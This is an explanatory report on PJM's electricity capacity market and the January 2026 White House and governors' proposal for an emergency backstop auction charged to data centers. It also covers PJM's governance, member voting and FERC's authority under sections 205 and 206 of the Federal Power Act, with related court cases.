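# Federal authority over PJM's electricity markets and the White House auction proposal of January 2026

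## What did the White House and the governors ask PJM to do?

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. About 67 million people live in its territory, which stretches from New Jersey to Chicago and includes northern Virginia, home to the world's largest concentration of data centers. On January 16, 2026, two members of President Donald Trump's cabinet and the governors of all 13 states announced a Statement of Principles Regarding PJM. In it, they urged the company to hold an emergency auction for new power plants and to have data centers bear the cost.

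The Statement was not binding. PJM's market rules change only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the five-member federal body that regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, accepts or orders the change. States largely regulate what households and data centers pay on their bills. Most of the Statement concerns the capacity market.

### How PJM pays for capacity

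PJM dispatches power plants, plans transmission lines and runs the markets, but it owns no plants and relies on other companies to build and maintain them. Those companies earn money by selling electricity, and they can earn a separate payment by selling capacity, which is a commitment to be available to supply power when the grid needs it. A plant that runs for only a few dozen hours a year may earn little from electricity but still be useful on the coldest morning in January.

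PJM counts capacity in megawatts of unforced capacity (UCAP), which is a plant's size reduced to reflect how dependably it is available at times of highest risk. For the 2027/2028 auction, PJM rated its reference plant, the standard model it uses in setting prices, at 77% of full size, so the owner of a 100-megawatt (MW) plant of that type could sell 77 MW.

Most capacity is sold in the base auction, formally the Base Residual Auction, which PJM holds once for each delivery year (June to May). PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve large enough that shortages are expected on only one day in ten years. The total, measured in unforced capacity, is the reliability requirement. Plant owners then offer their megawatts at a price, as do firms that pay customers to cut their use on request. PJM accepts the cheapest combination that its transmission lines can deliver. Where the lines impose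 no limit, every successful seller receives the same clearing price, in dollars per megawatt per day. Scarcity raises that price, and high prices are supposed to encourage companies to build new plants.

PJM designed the auction to run about three years ahead, which gives a winning developer time to build, but the commitment lasts only one year. The lead time has also shrunk recently, and the December 2025 auction came only 18 months before its delivery year. In its *Proposal to Extend The Price Cap and Price Floor* (2026), a filing at FERC, PJM attributed the delay to a long dispute there over minimum offer prices. It has since held base auctions about every six months to catch up. A developer could win a known price for a single year and have too little time to build a large plant before that year began. In January 2026, PJM's board conceded that one-year commitments may no longer give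 investors the steady revenue they need.

The buyers are load-serving entities, which are utilities and other suppliers that buy wholesale power to serve end customers. PJM charges them for capacity, and they recover the money from households, factories and data centers through retail rates. Some utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction. PJM does not control how a load-serving entity divides its costs among its customers, and much of the argument over the Statement is about this limit.

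### The auction that fell short

Capacity was cheap for years and then became expensive very quickly, as the results in PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) show.

| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Price times capacity sold ($ billion) | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/2023 | 50.00 | 3.9 | 19.9% |
| 2023/2024 | 34.13 | 2.2 | 20.3% |
| 2024/2025 | 28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% |
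| 2025/2026 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% |
| 2026/2027 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% |
| 2027/2028 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 14.8% |

At the last of these prices, the owner of 100 MW of unforced capacity earns about $12.2 million for the year. The dollar totals in the table overstate what customers pay, because many load-serving entities own plants or hold private contracts that protect them from the auction price.

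PJM announced the 2027/2028 auction result on December 17, 2025. It had secured 145,777 MW, including the capacity that some utilities supply for themselves, which was 6,623 MW, or about 6.6 gigawatts (GW), short of the reliability requirement of 152,400 MW. PJM later restated the gap as 6,517 MW, after allowing for customers who had promised to use less when prices rise. According to PJM, this was the first shortfall since the auction was created in 2007. The previous auction had exceeded its requirement by only 139 MW.

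Data centers account for nearly all the growth in demand between those two auctions. In its news release on the result, PJM (2025) put the forecast peak about 5,250 MW higher than a year earlier and attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the increase to data centers. The requirement rose by more, 6,295 MW according to Langbein (2025) in *Review of 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Results*, partly because PJM had also raised its target reserve margin from 19.1% to 20%. Supply offers grew by just 956 MW, and part of that growth came from PJM giving a higher reliability rating to customers who cut demand on request. Offers from power plants fell by about 800 MW.

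The data center figure is a forecast, and PJM did not present the shortfall as a prediction of blackouts. It expected to lower its demand forecast and thought some plants due for retirement might stay open. With those changes, it expected to come very close to the one-day-in-ten-years standard. The next base auction also fell short, and in July 2026 PJM (2026) reported a gap of 6,831 MW for 2028/2029.

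The last two prices in the table are at the ceiling of a temporary price collar, a floor and a ceiling that PJM had agreed with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. When PJM reran the December auction with the same offers but no collar, the price rose to $529.80 in most of the region and the total rose to $26.3 billion. PJM would have bought only about 800 MW more, so with those offers, the ceiling explains little of the shortfall. PJM added that it did not know how owners would have bid without a ceiling, and that a low ceiling can discourage investment over time.

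PJM and the Department of Energy disagree about why there was so little capacity for sale. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) starts with the closure of some 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, as environmental rules and poor economics pushed older coal units out of service. New gas plants made up for the closures while demand was flat, but the old surplus was gone by the time data centers began to drive up demand. A very large data center can come online within 12 to 18 months, faster than a power plant can be built to serve it. Developers have also abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing agreements to connect to the grid.

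The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the Statement, says that PJM has "forced" nearly 17 GW of dependable plants offline since 2020. It does not explain how PJM, which owns no plants, could have done this, and PJM's account of the closures is more convincing.

### Who signed the Statement

Doug Burgum, the secretary of the interior, and Chris Wright, the secretary of energy, signed for the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that Trump created in February 2025 and that the two men lead. The National Energy Dominance Council (2026) released a copy with signatures dated January 15 and 16. All 13 governors signed. Eight were Democrats, from Pennsylvania, Maryland, New Jersey, Delaware, Illinois, Michigan, Kentucky and North Carolina, and five were Republicans, from Ohio, Indiana,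 Virginia, West Virginia and Tennessee.

Three of the governors attended the announcement: Shapiro, Wes Moore of Maryland and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia. CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill* reported that it took place in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, also took part, according to Hug's (2026) analysis for the law firm Akin, *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*. PJM was not invited. It is less clear whether PJM had any input into the text. Hug understood that it had none, but a White House official told Bloomberg that the administration had discussed the plan with PJM executives.

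The Statement combined two proposals with different origins. An aide to Shapiro told Kramer (2026), for *Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices*, that the auction was the White House's idea. Shapiro wanted the price ceiling extended, and he made federal support for that a condition of attending. According to the aide, the White House proposed the meeting, the document and its support for the ceiling all within the preceding week.

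### The demands

There are seven headings in the Statement: six requests to PJM and one promise by the governors.

The White House and the governors mainly asked PJM to hold a "Reliability Backstop Auction", a one-time purchase of new capacity, beginning by September 2026. PJM's existing rules allow for a backstop only after three base auctions in a row have fallen short by more than one percentage point of reserve margin, and even then PJM must first file with FERC. The December auction was the first such shortfall. The signatories wanted PJM to act after that one shortfall and to skip the Critical Issue Fast Path (CIFP), its accelerated process for consulting companies and others with a stake in its markets. CSIS's *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention* quotes the instruction that "no further CIFP processes are necessary."

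Winning plants would receive 15 years of price certainty instead of one. This would address the developer's problem described above, because a lender can finance a plant far more easily against 15 years of known revenue than against one. The law firms differ on which plants would qualify. Hug says the 15-year commitments are for new "baseload" generation, a label the Energy Department applies to coal, gas and nuclear plants. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026) uses the broader phrase "new capacity resources".

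The signatories asked PJM to charge backstop costs to load-serving entities whose new data centers had neither bought new capacity of their own nor agreed to cut their use when the grid runs short. If a utility took on 1,000 MW of new data centers, and their owners had paid for 300 MW of new plant and agreed to switch off another 200 MW on request, the utility would, on a plain reading, bear the backstop costs for the other 500 MW. Any costs left over would fall on load-serving entities according to each one's "remaining net short position", roughly the capacity it must cover minus what it owns or has under contract.

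Much of the early press coverage described a different arrangement. Bloomberg News' *Trump moves to make data centers pay for surging power costs* (2026), published the day before the announcement, reported that technology companies would bid for the 15-year contracts themselves and would be the only bidders. In both law firms' accounts of the cost terms, PJM buys the capacity and bills load-serving entities. Unlike a bidder, a company charged through its utility does not decide how much capacity to buy or at what price.

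The third request was to keep the price collar, at roughly $175 to $325 per megawatt-day, for the next two base auctions, which cover 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. Shapiro's office claimed this would save consumers up to $27 billion. Together with the 15-year term, the extension would give new plants long guarantees while limiting what existing plants could earn. PJM asked FERC for the extension in February 2026, and July's auction cleared at the new ceiling of $325.

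The White House and the governors also asked PJM to tighten its load forecasts by counting a large new customer only if there was a real commitment behind it. According to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*, a signed energy service agreement, credit or collateral, or some other material commitment would qualify. The forecast determines the reliability requirement, and therefore the size of the shortfall that the emergency auction is meant to fill. Developers often approach several utilities about one project, and each utility may count it. The association cites an analysis by the consultancy Grid Strategies, which found that utilities nationwide expected 90 GW of new demand by 2030, while other analysts expected about 65 GW.

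Later events supported the worry. In November 2026, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW through the backstop, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers.

The signatories also asked PJM to speed up interconnection, the process of studying and approving a new plant's connection to the grid. They asked it to move faster on the batch of projects then under study, to give priority to plants it had already picked for their reliability and to any winners of the backstop auction, and to cut study times to 150 days or less. PJM's own target for new applications was one to two years. Quicker studies would help future projects more than the immediate gap, because about 57 GW of projects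 had already finished PJM's studies by December 2025, and many had stalled over local permits, equipment or financing.

The signatories' sixth request was that PJM return to "market fundamentals". They wanted PJM to start working with its stakeholders immediately to reform the capacity market, and to have the new rules ready for the base auction planned for May 2027. They thought stakeholder consultation was unnecessary for a 15-year purchase, but still wanted it for the permanent rules.

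The governors promised to take a step that PJM could not. They agreed to "use all available authorities" to ensure that state utility commissions design rates that pass the backstop costs on to new data centers, with the same exceptions for those that bring their own capacity or agree to be curtailed. Without such rates, households could end up paying charges that PJM sends to a utility because of its data centers. Mills (2026), PJM's chief executive, quoted the promise in a May 5 letter to the governors and asked them to act on it as soon as possible. Two signatories, Youngkin and Phil Murphy of New Jersey, had left office by then, so the letter went to their successors.

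### The $15 billion

Officials put a dollar value on the plan without showing how they calculated it. On January 15, Bloomberg reported that an anonymous White House official had said the contracts could support some $15 billion worth of new plants if PJM went along. A day later, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) said officials were urging PJM to bring about "more than $15 billion of reliable baseload power generation".

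The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It states that the administration had "secured an agreement" to advance the projects and that a coalition of technology companies had "committed to funding" them. The release names no company, and the Statement's signatories were two federal officials and 13 governors.

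The $15 billion figure is at least plausible in size. Energy Connects' *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026) cites a Jefferies estimate that $15 billion would buy as much as 7.5 GW, or about $2 billion per gigawatt. That capacity is close to the 6.6 GW shortfall, so the White House may have based the figure on the cost of filling it. But if 7.5 GW is the plants' full size, PJM's 77% rating for its reference plant would reduce it to about 5.8 GW of unforced capacity, which is less than the shortfall. The $15 billion is an estimate of what an auction might lead developers to build, and nobody had pledged the money.

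### A request, not an order

Officials described the document they had signed inconsistently. The Energy Department's release describes them as "urging" PJM, but it also quotes Wright referring to "our directives". Burgum called the plan "essentially guidance", which fits the text, in which the signatories urge PJM to file new rules with FERC. Trump issued no executive order for the plan. He had used them for other energy measures, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out in Gravel2Gavel's *Trump Administration and Mid-Atlantic Region Governors Announce Emergency Reliability Action*.

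PJM treated the Statement as advice. Hours after the announcement, its board published its own plan for large new customers, which also called for a backstop purchase. PJM's *Informational Report* (2026), filed at FERC on January 20, lists the Statement among the things that would inform the company's talks with stakeholders.

PJM was still under political pressure to act. Shapiro had threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM, and he repeated the threat at the announcement. Wright said he would be surprised if PJM did not produce something like what the signatories wanted. But political pressure alone could not change PJM's tariff, the FERC-approved document that sets its rates and market rules. Hug saw two ways for the requests to take effect: PJM could propose the changes itself, or FERC could open a case to compel them, on its own initiative or at the request of others.

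## Who can change PJM's market rules?

To propose the changes itself, PJM needed the agreement of its Board of Managers but not of its member companies. The board can ask FERC to change most capacity market rules after consulting the members, even if they object. Changes to some other rules need the members' approval, and the utilities that own the transmission lines control the rules on their own rates. Who can propose a change depends largely on which document contains the rule.

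### The board, the staff and the members

PJM's members are the companies that use its grid and trade in its markets, including utilities, power producers, traders and large customers. Under PJM's *Operating Agreement*, the contract that sets out how the company works, the members elect the board's nine voting directors for three-year terms. PJM's president also sits on the board but cannot vote. Former directors, officers and employees of a member company must wait two years before joining the board, and board members generally cannot do business with PJM's members while they serve.

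The members have limited influence over who the candidates are. A nominating committee of representatives of the members and the board hires an independent consultant to find qualified people, then nominates one person for each vacancy. If the members reject a nominee, the committee proposes another from the consultant's list.

The board's main duty is to make sure the staff keep the grid reliable and run a competitive, non-discriminatory market, without undue influence from any member or group of members. In an August 2026 motion to amend the agreement, the power producer Vistra and the utility company Exelon proposed adding the benefit of consumers to that duty (Vistra and Exelon, 2026).

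PJM's staff run the grid and the markets, write the manuals of detailed procedures, and submit its filings to FERC. Members cannot take part in managing the company. The Members Committee elects the board, amends the Operating Agreement, and advises on everything else.

### How the members vote

PJM groups its members into five sectors for voting: end-use customers, electric distributors, generation owners, transmission owners and, for most of the remaining companies, "other suppliers". A company that qualifies for several must choose one, according to PJM's *Membership & Sector Selection*. State consumer advocates, who represent households in utility cases, can vote in the end-use customer sector, with one vote per state. State utility commissions can send only non-voting representatives, and the governors who signed the Statement had no vote of their own.

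Every sector has one vote, however many companies belong to it. PJM splits that vote between yes and no in proportion to the companies' votes and ignores abstentions. To pass, a motion needs a total of more than 0.667 times the number of sectors taking part, which is 3.335 when all five do. Here is how an invented motion might fare:

| Sector | Companies for | Companies against | Sector's yes vote |
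|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Generation owners | 6 | 24 | 0.20 |
| Other suppliers | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Electric distributors | 36 | 4 | 0.90 |
| End-use customers | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Total | 90 | 52 | 3.30 |

The motion fails, although 63% of the companies voted for it. A single company's vote has more weight in a small sector. If one transmission owner switched to yes, that sector's yes vote would rise to 0.83 and the motion would pass with 3.38. If one of the other suppliers switched instead, the total would reach only about 3.33 and the motion would still fail.

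Two sectors can block a motion if all their members oppose it, but one sector cannot, because the other four could still supply 4.00 votes. For example, if all the generation owners and other suppliers voted against an amendment, it could get no more than 3.00 votes, even if every utility and customer voted for it.

Members do sometimes agree. PJM (2023) told FERC that in January 2023 the committee just below the Members Committee, which votes in the same way, backed a change to how PJM counts power plants' capacity by 4.529 out of 5. Disputes over the capacity market can also end with no proposal passing. *Surrebuttal Testimony of Paul Peterson*, evidence for a consumer advocate in a Maryland merger case, describes three votes on November 21, 2013, about how one type of demand reduction should compete in capacity auctions. All three proposals failed, with scores of 2.92, 2.23 and 2.71, although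 two had more than half of the sector vote.

Members need only a simple majority, more than 2.5 votes out of 5, to elect a board member. The agreement makes no such exception for removal, so members who dislike a filing appear to need the usual 3.335 votes to remove a board member.

### Which document contains the rule

Section 205 of the Federal Power Act lets a utility or grid operator propose changes to its own rates and rules, and FERC normally responds within 60 days. Anyone without the right to file under section 205 must use section 206, which has no fixed deadline and requires FERC to find the existing rule unlawful before changing it. PJM's governing documents divide the right to file under section 205 among several bodies.

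| Document | What it covers | Who decides on a section 205 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff, apart from transmission owners' rates | Capacity auctions, grid connections and other PJM services | The board, after consulting members |
| Reliability Assurance Agreement | The capacity obligations of load-serving entities | The board |
| Operating Agreement | PJM's governance, the energy market and transmission planning | The Members Committee |
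| Transmission owners' parts of the tariff | The owners' revenue and the design of their rates | The transmission owners |

Section 9.2(a) of the tariff gives PJM an "exclusive and unilateral right" to file changes to its terms, as PJM (2024) pointed out in a complaint to FERC. Section 9.2(b) requires PJM to consult the members first, but PJM does not need their consent. The rules for the capacity auctions are in Attachment DD of the tariff, so the board controls them.

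The board also controls the Reliability Assurance Agreement, which load-serving entities sign and which sets how much capacity they must have. *Federal Law Guides Changes*, a guide by PJM's staff, lists board approval as the condition for amending it. PJM (2018) reflected this difference when it described a set of corrections to all three documents, writing that the Members Committee "endorsed" the changes to the tariff and the Reliability Assurance Agreement but "approved" those to the Operating Agreement. For the Reliability Assurance Agreement, PJM cited section 16.4, which requires board action.

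The Operating Agreement is harder for the board to change. Anyone proposing an amendment must submit it to the board for comment. The Members Committee must then pass it by the sector vote described above, and FERC must accept it. If the members refuse, the board can go to FERC under section 206, but it must show that the existing provision is unlawful. The energy market rules appear in both the Operating Agreement and the tariff, so the board has less freedom over PJM's daily electricity trading than over its capacity auctions.

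In 2024, the members used this veto to stop the board from moving the rules for planning transmission lines from the Operating Agreement to the tariff, where the board could have filed changes to them without a vote (RTO Insider, *Members Vote Against Granting PJM Filing Rights over Planning*). PJM then complained to FERC under section 206 that every other regional grid operator could propose changes to its planning rules independently.

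PJM explained in its complaint that the transmission owners had put the planning rules in the Operating Agreement to give it more independence, because in 1997 it could not change its own tariff without their consent. Once PJM gained control of most of the tariff, the arrangement reduced its independence. FERC (2024) ruled on the request that December, and the planning rules were still in the Operating Agreement in 2026.

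The White House and the governors asked for changes to the tariff, so PJM's members could advise the board to drop the emergency auction but could not veto a filing. Any member could also oppose the filing at FERC or bring its own section 206 complaint about the existing rules.

### Why FERC could not take away the utilities' filing rights

The transmission owners' powers are separate from those of the board and the Members Committee. Section 9.1(a) of the tariff, reproduced in PJM (2018), gives them the exclusive right to propose changes to their revenue and to the design of their transmission rates. They must consult the Members Committee first, and a notice attached to a letter from OPSI (2020), the association of state utility regulators in PJM, shows them doing so. They also have their own contract with PJM, the Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement. A committee of transmission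 owners votes on amendments to that agreement, as it did for a filing by the PJM Transmission Owners (2024).

FERC tried to give PJM more of these powers in 1997, when it approved PJM's restructuring and required the utilities to give up their right to propose changes to transmission rate design. The utilities sued, and in 2002 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Atlantic City Electric v. FERC*.

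The court based its reasoning on the difference between sections 205 and 206. Section 205 gives utilities the right to propose their own rates and gives FERC the job of reviewing them. Under section 206, FERC can replace an existing rate only after finding it unlawful. A utility may sign away some of its filing rights by contract, but FERC cannot force it to do so. An opinion article in Utility Dive quotes the court's conclusion that FERC had eliminated "the very thing that the statute was designed to protect".

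It is less clear how much else the ruling protects. In the 2024 dispute over planning rules, PJM cited the case to argue that the right to plan the utilities' lines ultimately belonged to the utilities, so PJM needed their agreement before it could move the rules. State regulators took a narrower view. OPSI (2024) argued that the existing contract already allowed the move without an amendment. The Utility Dive article applies the court's reasoning to PJM itself, as a utility under the Federal Power Act, and objects to proposals that would make PJM file changes at states' request even when it opposes them.

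If that reading is right, FERC could not simply tell PJM's board to submit the White House's auction as its own proposal. FERC would first have to find PJM's existing rules unlawful.

### The Critical Issue Fast Path

Most rule changes start with PJM's members or managers. One of them writes a "problem statement" and presents it to the members, according to an explainer by Pennsylvania House Democrats (2025). Committees then work on solutions, and those that pass go to the Members Committee. State regulators can also suggest changes.

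The Critical Issue Fast Path speeds up this work for urgent problems. The board starts it with a letter naming the issue. In the first three of its four stages, staff and stakeholders define the problem, suggest solutions and develop them into full proposals. In Stage 4, the sponsors present their proposals to the board, whose members can ask questions, and the Members Committee votes. The board then decides and explains its decision in a public letter.

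The fast path on large new customers took about five months, from the board's opening letter of August 8, 2025 to its decision on January 16, 2026. The board opened another fast path for the backstop on April 8, 2026. Staff set out the issue two days later in PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) and published a detailed proposal by the end of June.

The members' votes in this process are advisory because the board already has the right to file changes to the tariff and the Reliability Assurance Agreement. Binding votes would give the members a veto that neither document provides. A fast path does not expand the board's powers either. If the board's chosen solution required amending the Operating Agreement, the board would still need the members' approval or a successful section 206 case.

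The board can combine parts of different proposals. In PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board took its forecasting changes from PJM's staff. Its plan for cutting power to some new large customers in an emergency drew on proposals from state legislators, an environmental group and consumer advocates. For the backstop, it asked staff to consider ideas from a coalition that included the power producers Constellation and Talen as well as Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

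In 2023, the board had similarly adopted its own variant of the staff's proposal after a fast-path process on the capacity market, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Board of Managers* page. It instructed the staff on September 27, and PJM filed changes to the tariff and the Reliability Assurance Agreement on October 13, according to the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report.

A strong vote can still help PJM at FERC, as its use of the 4.529 result suggests. But the tariff requires only consultation, and the fast path comes from PJM's own stakeholder manual, Manual 34. The board could probably have skipped the fast path, as the White House and the governors wanted, and consulted members more briefly. It chose to hold workshops and then use the fast path.

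### The backstop already in the tariff

PJM already has a backstop rule, section 16 of Attachment DD, which is triggered when three base auctions in a row fall short.

The December 2025 auction's reserve margin was about five points below the target, and a gap of just over one point would have been enough for the auction to count. It was the first in the sequence, and only one more auction had been held by the time PJM filed its backstop proposal in July 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). The 2029/2030 auction was the earliest that could complete the sequence.

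One reason to wait for three is that a single shortage may correct itself. The high price should attract more offers to later auctions, and PJM can also buy capacity for the year that fell short in smaller "incremental" auctions, held between the base auction and the delivery year. According to P3 (2026), a trade group of power producers in PJM, these auctions are the normal remedy, in which PJM works out how much capacity is missing and where, and tries to buy it. A long-term purchase after one bad result could leave customers paying for plants that the market would have supplied anyway.

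That remedy looked weak after the December auction. PJM had already bought nearly all the capacity that sellers offered, so the incremental auctions could close the gap only if sellers made new offers or PJM lowered its demand forecast. Developers had too little time to build many large plants. PJM staff's June paper, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), projected that the shortage could reach 50 to 60 GW within a decade. If that forecast is even roughly right, waiting for a third auction to fall short would delay plants that already take years to build.

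The board could not waive the three-auction rule. The filed rate doctrine requires PJM to follow any rule FERC has accepted until someone changes it through the Federal Power Act. To act sooner, PJM needed FERC to accept a new rule.

PJM would have needed a filing even if the third shortage had already happened. The board said in January that the existing backstop provisions were "not sufficiently detailed". It told staff to work out the price, length and quantity of the contracts, and which load-serving entities should pay for them.

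## What can FERC approve, reject or order?

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC can accept or reject a market rule that PJM files, but it can make only minor changes to it. To impose a substantially different rule, FERC needs a case under section 206 of the act, and those cases usually take much longer. The act does not let FERC order a company to build a power plant.

### The federal share of the electricity business

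Section 201 of the Act (16 U.S.C. § 824) gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales. A wholesale sale is one to a buyer that will resell the power, so the states keep authority over a utility's sales to households.

Section 201 also denies FERC jurisdiction over "facilities used for the generation of electric energy", except where the Act specifically provides otherwise. States largely decide which power plants companies may build and where. Under section 207, FERC can order a utility to improve inadequate interstate service if a state commission complains, but it cannot force the utility to enlarge its power plants to do so.

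A capacity auction falls near this boundary because PJM buys commitments at wholesale partly to get plants built. FERC regulates the auction under sections 205 and 206, which cover wholesale rates and the rules that affect them.

### A section 205 filing, step by step

PJM starts by filing its new tariff language and a proposed effective date. Under section 205 (§ 824d in the U.S. Code), it must normally give FERC and the public 60 days' notice. Power producers, customers and state agencies use part of that time to file comments and protests.

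PJM has to show that its proposed rule is just and reasonable and does not unduly favor anyone. It does not have to show that the existing rule is bad or that the new one is the best available. FERC must accept a proposal that meets the standard, even if the commissioners would have designed it differently. Opponents of a backstop therefore cannot defeat it just by offering a better plan.

If FERC accepts the filing outright, the rule takes effect on the date set. If FERC rejects it, the old rule stays and PJM can try again. FERC can also suspend a new rule for up to five months while it holds a hearing, which may be entirely in writing. It did this with the backstop in September 2026. If the five months pass without a decision, the rule takes effect anyway.

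Suspension also protects customers' right to refunds. Suppose a utility raises a charge from $10 million to $12 million a month. FERC suspends the increase, then lets the utility collect it while the hearing continues. Six months later, FERC decides that only $11 million a month was justified. If FERC had ordered the utility to keep a record of the extra money, it could make the utility repay $6 million with interest. If FERC had let the increase take effect without a suspension, it could have changed the charge only through section 206, as FERC argued in a court case involving Xcel Energy Services.

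Refunds are less practical for a backstop. PJM would pass most of the money on to plant owners, and a bank would hesitate to lend against 15 years of revenue that the owner might have to return.

The president appoints FERC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent, under the *Federal Power Act*. All five seats were full in June 2026, but a vacancy or a recusal can produce a tie. If the commissioners split two to two or FERC lacks a quorum, the filing takes effect when the 60 days run out. Each commissioner must then publish a statement of their views.

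Since 2018, the law has treated such a deadlock as an order accepting the filing, which opponents can appeal. Before then, FERC had defended letting disputed rates take effect without a decision, in a case involving the consumer group Public Citizen. A deadlock helps PJM when it has filed a new rule, but it would block a section 206 order, which needs a majority.

### Why section 206 is slower

FERC can open a section 206 case on its own initiative or after a complaint from a power producer, a customer, a state agency or PJM itself. FERC must first find that the existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and then set a just and reasonable replacement. FERC or the complainant must prove that the existing rule is unlawful.

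To order the White House's auction this way, FERC might reason that PJM's capacity rules no longer secured enough supply. It would then need evidence to decide how much PJM should buy, for how long, and who should pay. In a section 205 case, PJM gathers that evidence and works out those terms before the 60 days begin.

Section 206 requires FERC to act "as speedily as possible". If FERC has not decided after 180 days, it must explain the delay and estimate when it will decide. FERC also sets a date from which customers may receive refunds, normally for no more than 15 months. That date can be no earlier than the complaint or, if FERC started the case itself, the public notice.

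FERC often begins a section 206 proceeding with a preliminary finding. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued on June 18, it said PJM's tariff appeared unlawful because it lacked adequate rules on transmission service for large loads. FERC gave PJM and the transmission owners 60 days to defend the tariff or suggest changes. FERC itself normally has 60 days to decide a section 205 filing.

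The backstop and an older dispute over capacity offers show how much the two routes can differ. In 2016, the power producer Calpine and others complained about PJM's minimum offer price rule, which stops certain plants from pushing down the price for everyone by offering capacity too cheaply.

| Time since filing | Section 205: PJM's backstop | Section 206: Calpine's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 31, 2026: PJM files its proposal | March 21, 2016: Calpine and others file a complaint |
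| 60 days | September 29, 2026: FERC accepts the proposal but suspends it for five months | No decision |
| 2 years, 3 months | | June 29, 2018: FERC rules on the complaint and asks for evidence on a replacement |
| 2 years, 5 months | | August 28, 2018: First comments are due |
| 3 years, 4 months | | July 25, 2019: FERC halts the next base auction because it still has no replacement |

The dates for the backstop come from PJM and Troutman Energy Report (2026). FERC had hoped to settle the replacement rule by early January 2019, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The cloud over future PJM capacity auctions*. After missing that target, FERC decided that delaying the auction would give the market more certainty than holding it under the old rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Indefinitely Suspends PJM 2019 Auction to Establish Base Rates* (2019). A commissioner later wrote in a statement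 published by FERC that PJM had been in "a constant state of triage" ever since.

PJM got a ruling on its section 205 filing within two months, while Calpine waited more than two years for a ruling on its complaint. Calpine's case was unusually slow, and the September order did not settle every question about the backstop.

### How much of a filing can FERC rewrite?

If FERC supports most of a proposal, it can suggest minor changes to the rest, and PJM can accept them without filing a new proposal. In *NRG Power Marketing, LLC v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FERC had exceeded this authority by proposing changes that were more than minor, even though PJM had accepted them.

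The dispute began with a compromise between power producers and load-serving entities. PJM's minimum offer price rule set a floor for new plants' offers, but an owner could offer below it by proving that a plant's costs were lower. Many producers thought these case-by-case reviews let state-subsidized plants drive down the price. In December 2012, PJM asked FERC to let it replace the reviews with two standard exemptions, one mainly for plants without subsidies and the other for certain load-serving entities that generated some of their own power. Plants with no exemption would face the floor for three years instead of one.

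In May 2013, FERC said it would accept the exemptions only if PJM kept the reviews, and it rejected the three-year floor. PJM agreed. Load-serving entities got the exemptions they wanted, but producers lost much of what they had bargained for, and several went to court.

The D.C. Circuit held that FERC had created an "entirely new rate scheme", looser than both PJM's proposal and the old rules. PJM's consent did not fix the legal problem, because other companies had been unable to comment on FERC's version before FERC issued its decision. The court struck down FERC's orders on the disputed parts.

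The ruling limits what FERC can do with a backstop proposal that it only partly likes. FERC could probably ask PJM to correct a small flaw. But if it replaced PJM's method of sharing the costs, opponents could argue that it had designed a different plan, since many companies' views of a backstop depend on who pays. A safer option is to explain its objections and invite a new section 205 filing, or to open a section 206 case alongside the original case. FERC did both in September 2026.

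### Changing the rules after an auction has started

The filed-rate doctrine binds FERC as well as PJM. FERC can accept a new auction rule for the future, but it generally cannot change the consequences of steps PJM has already taken under an old one. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit enforced that limit even though customers were likely to pay more as a result.

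In August 2022, PJM posted the amount of capacity that an area covering parts of Delaware, Maryland and Virginia would need for 2024/2025. It had expected certain large power plants and solar farms to take part in the auction and had raised the requirement in case they failed. Many of them made no offers, so the area needed less capacity than PJM had posted. PJM noticed the problem in December, after offers had closed, and estimated that it could cost customers more than $100 million. It withheld the results and asked FERC to let it lower the requirement.

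FERC agreed, reasoning that PJM had not yet set the prices or awarded any commitments. The Third Circuit overturned that decision for the 2024/2025 auction. PJM's tariff required it to use the figure it had posted, so using a different one changed the legal consequence of that posting. Fairness to customers could not justify the change, because Congress had given priority to predictable rates. The court left PJM free to use its new rule in later auctions.

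PJM reran the auction with the original figure. It paid $182.8 million more for 1.9% more capacity, according to the D.C. Circuit in *Maryland Office of People's Counsel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. State agencies and customers filed a section 206 complaint, which FERC rejected, saying the Third Circuit had left it no choice.

On January 13, 2026, three days before the White House announcement, the D.C. Circuit told FERC to reconsider its denial of refunds to these customers. The Third Circuit had ruled only on section 205, and refunds under section 206 are a narrow exception to the ban on retroactive changes. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the customers were entitled to refunds. In April, PJM (2026) urged FERC to deny refunds again, arguing that the filed-rate doctrine still barred any change to the auction's outcome.

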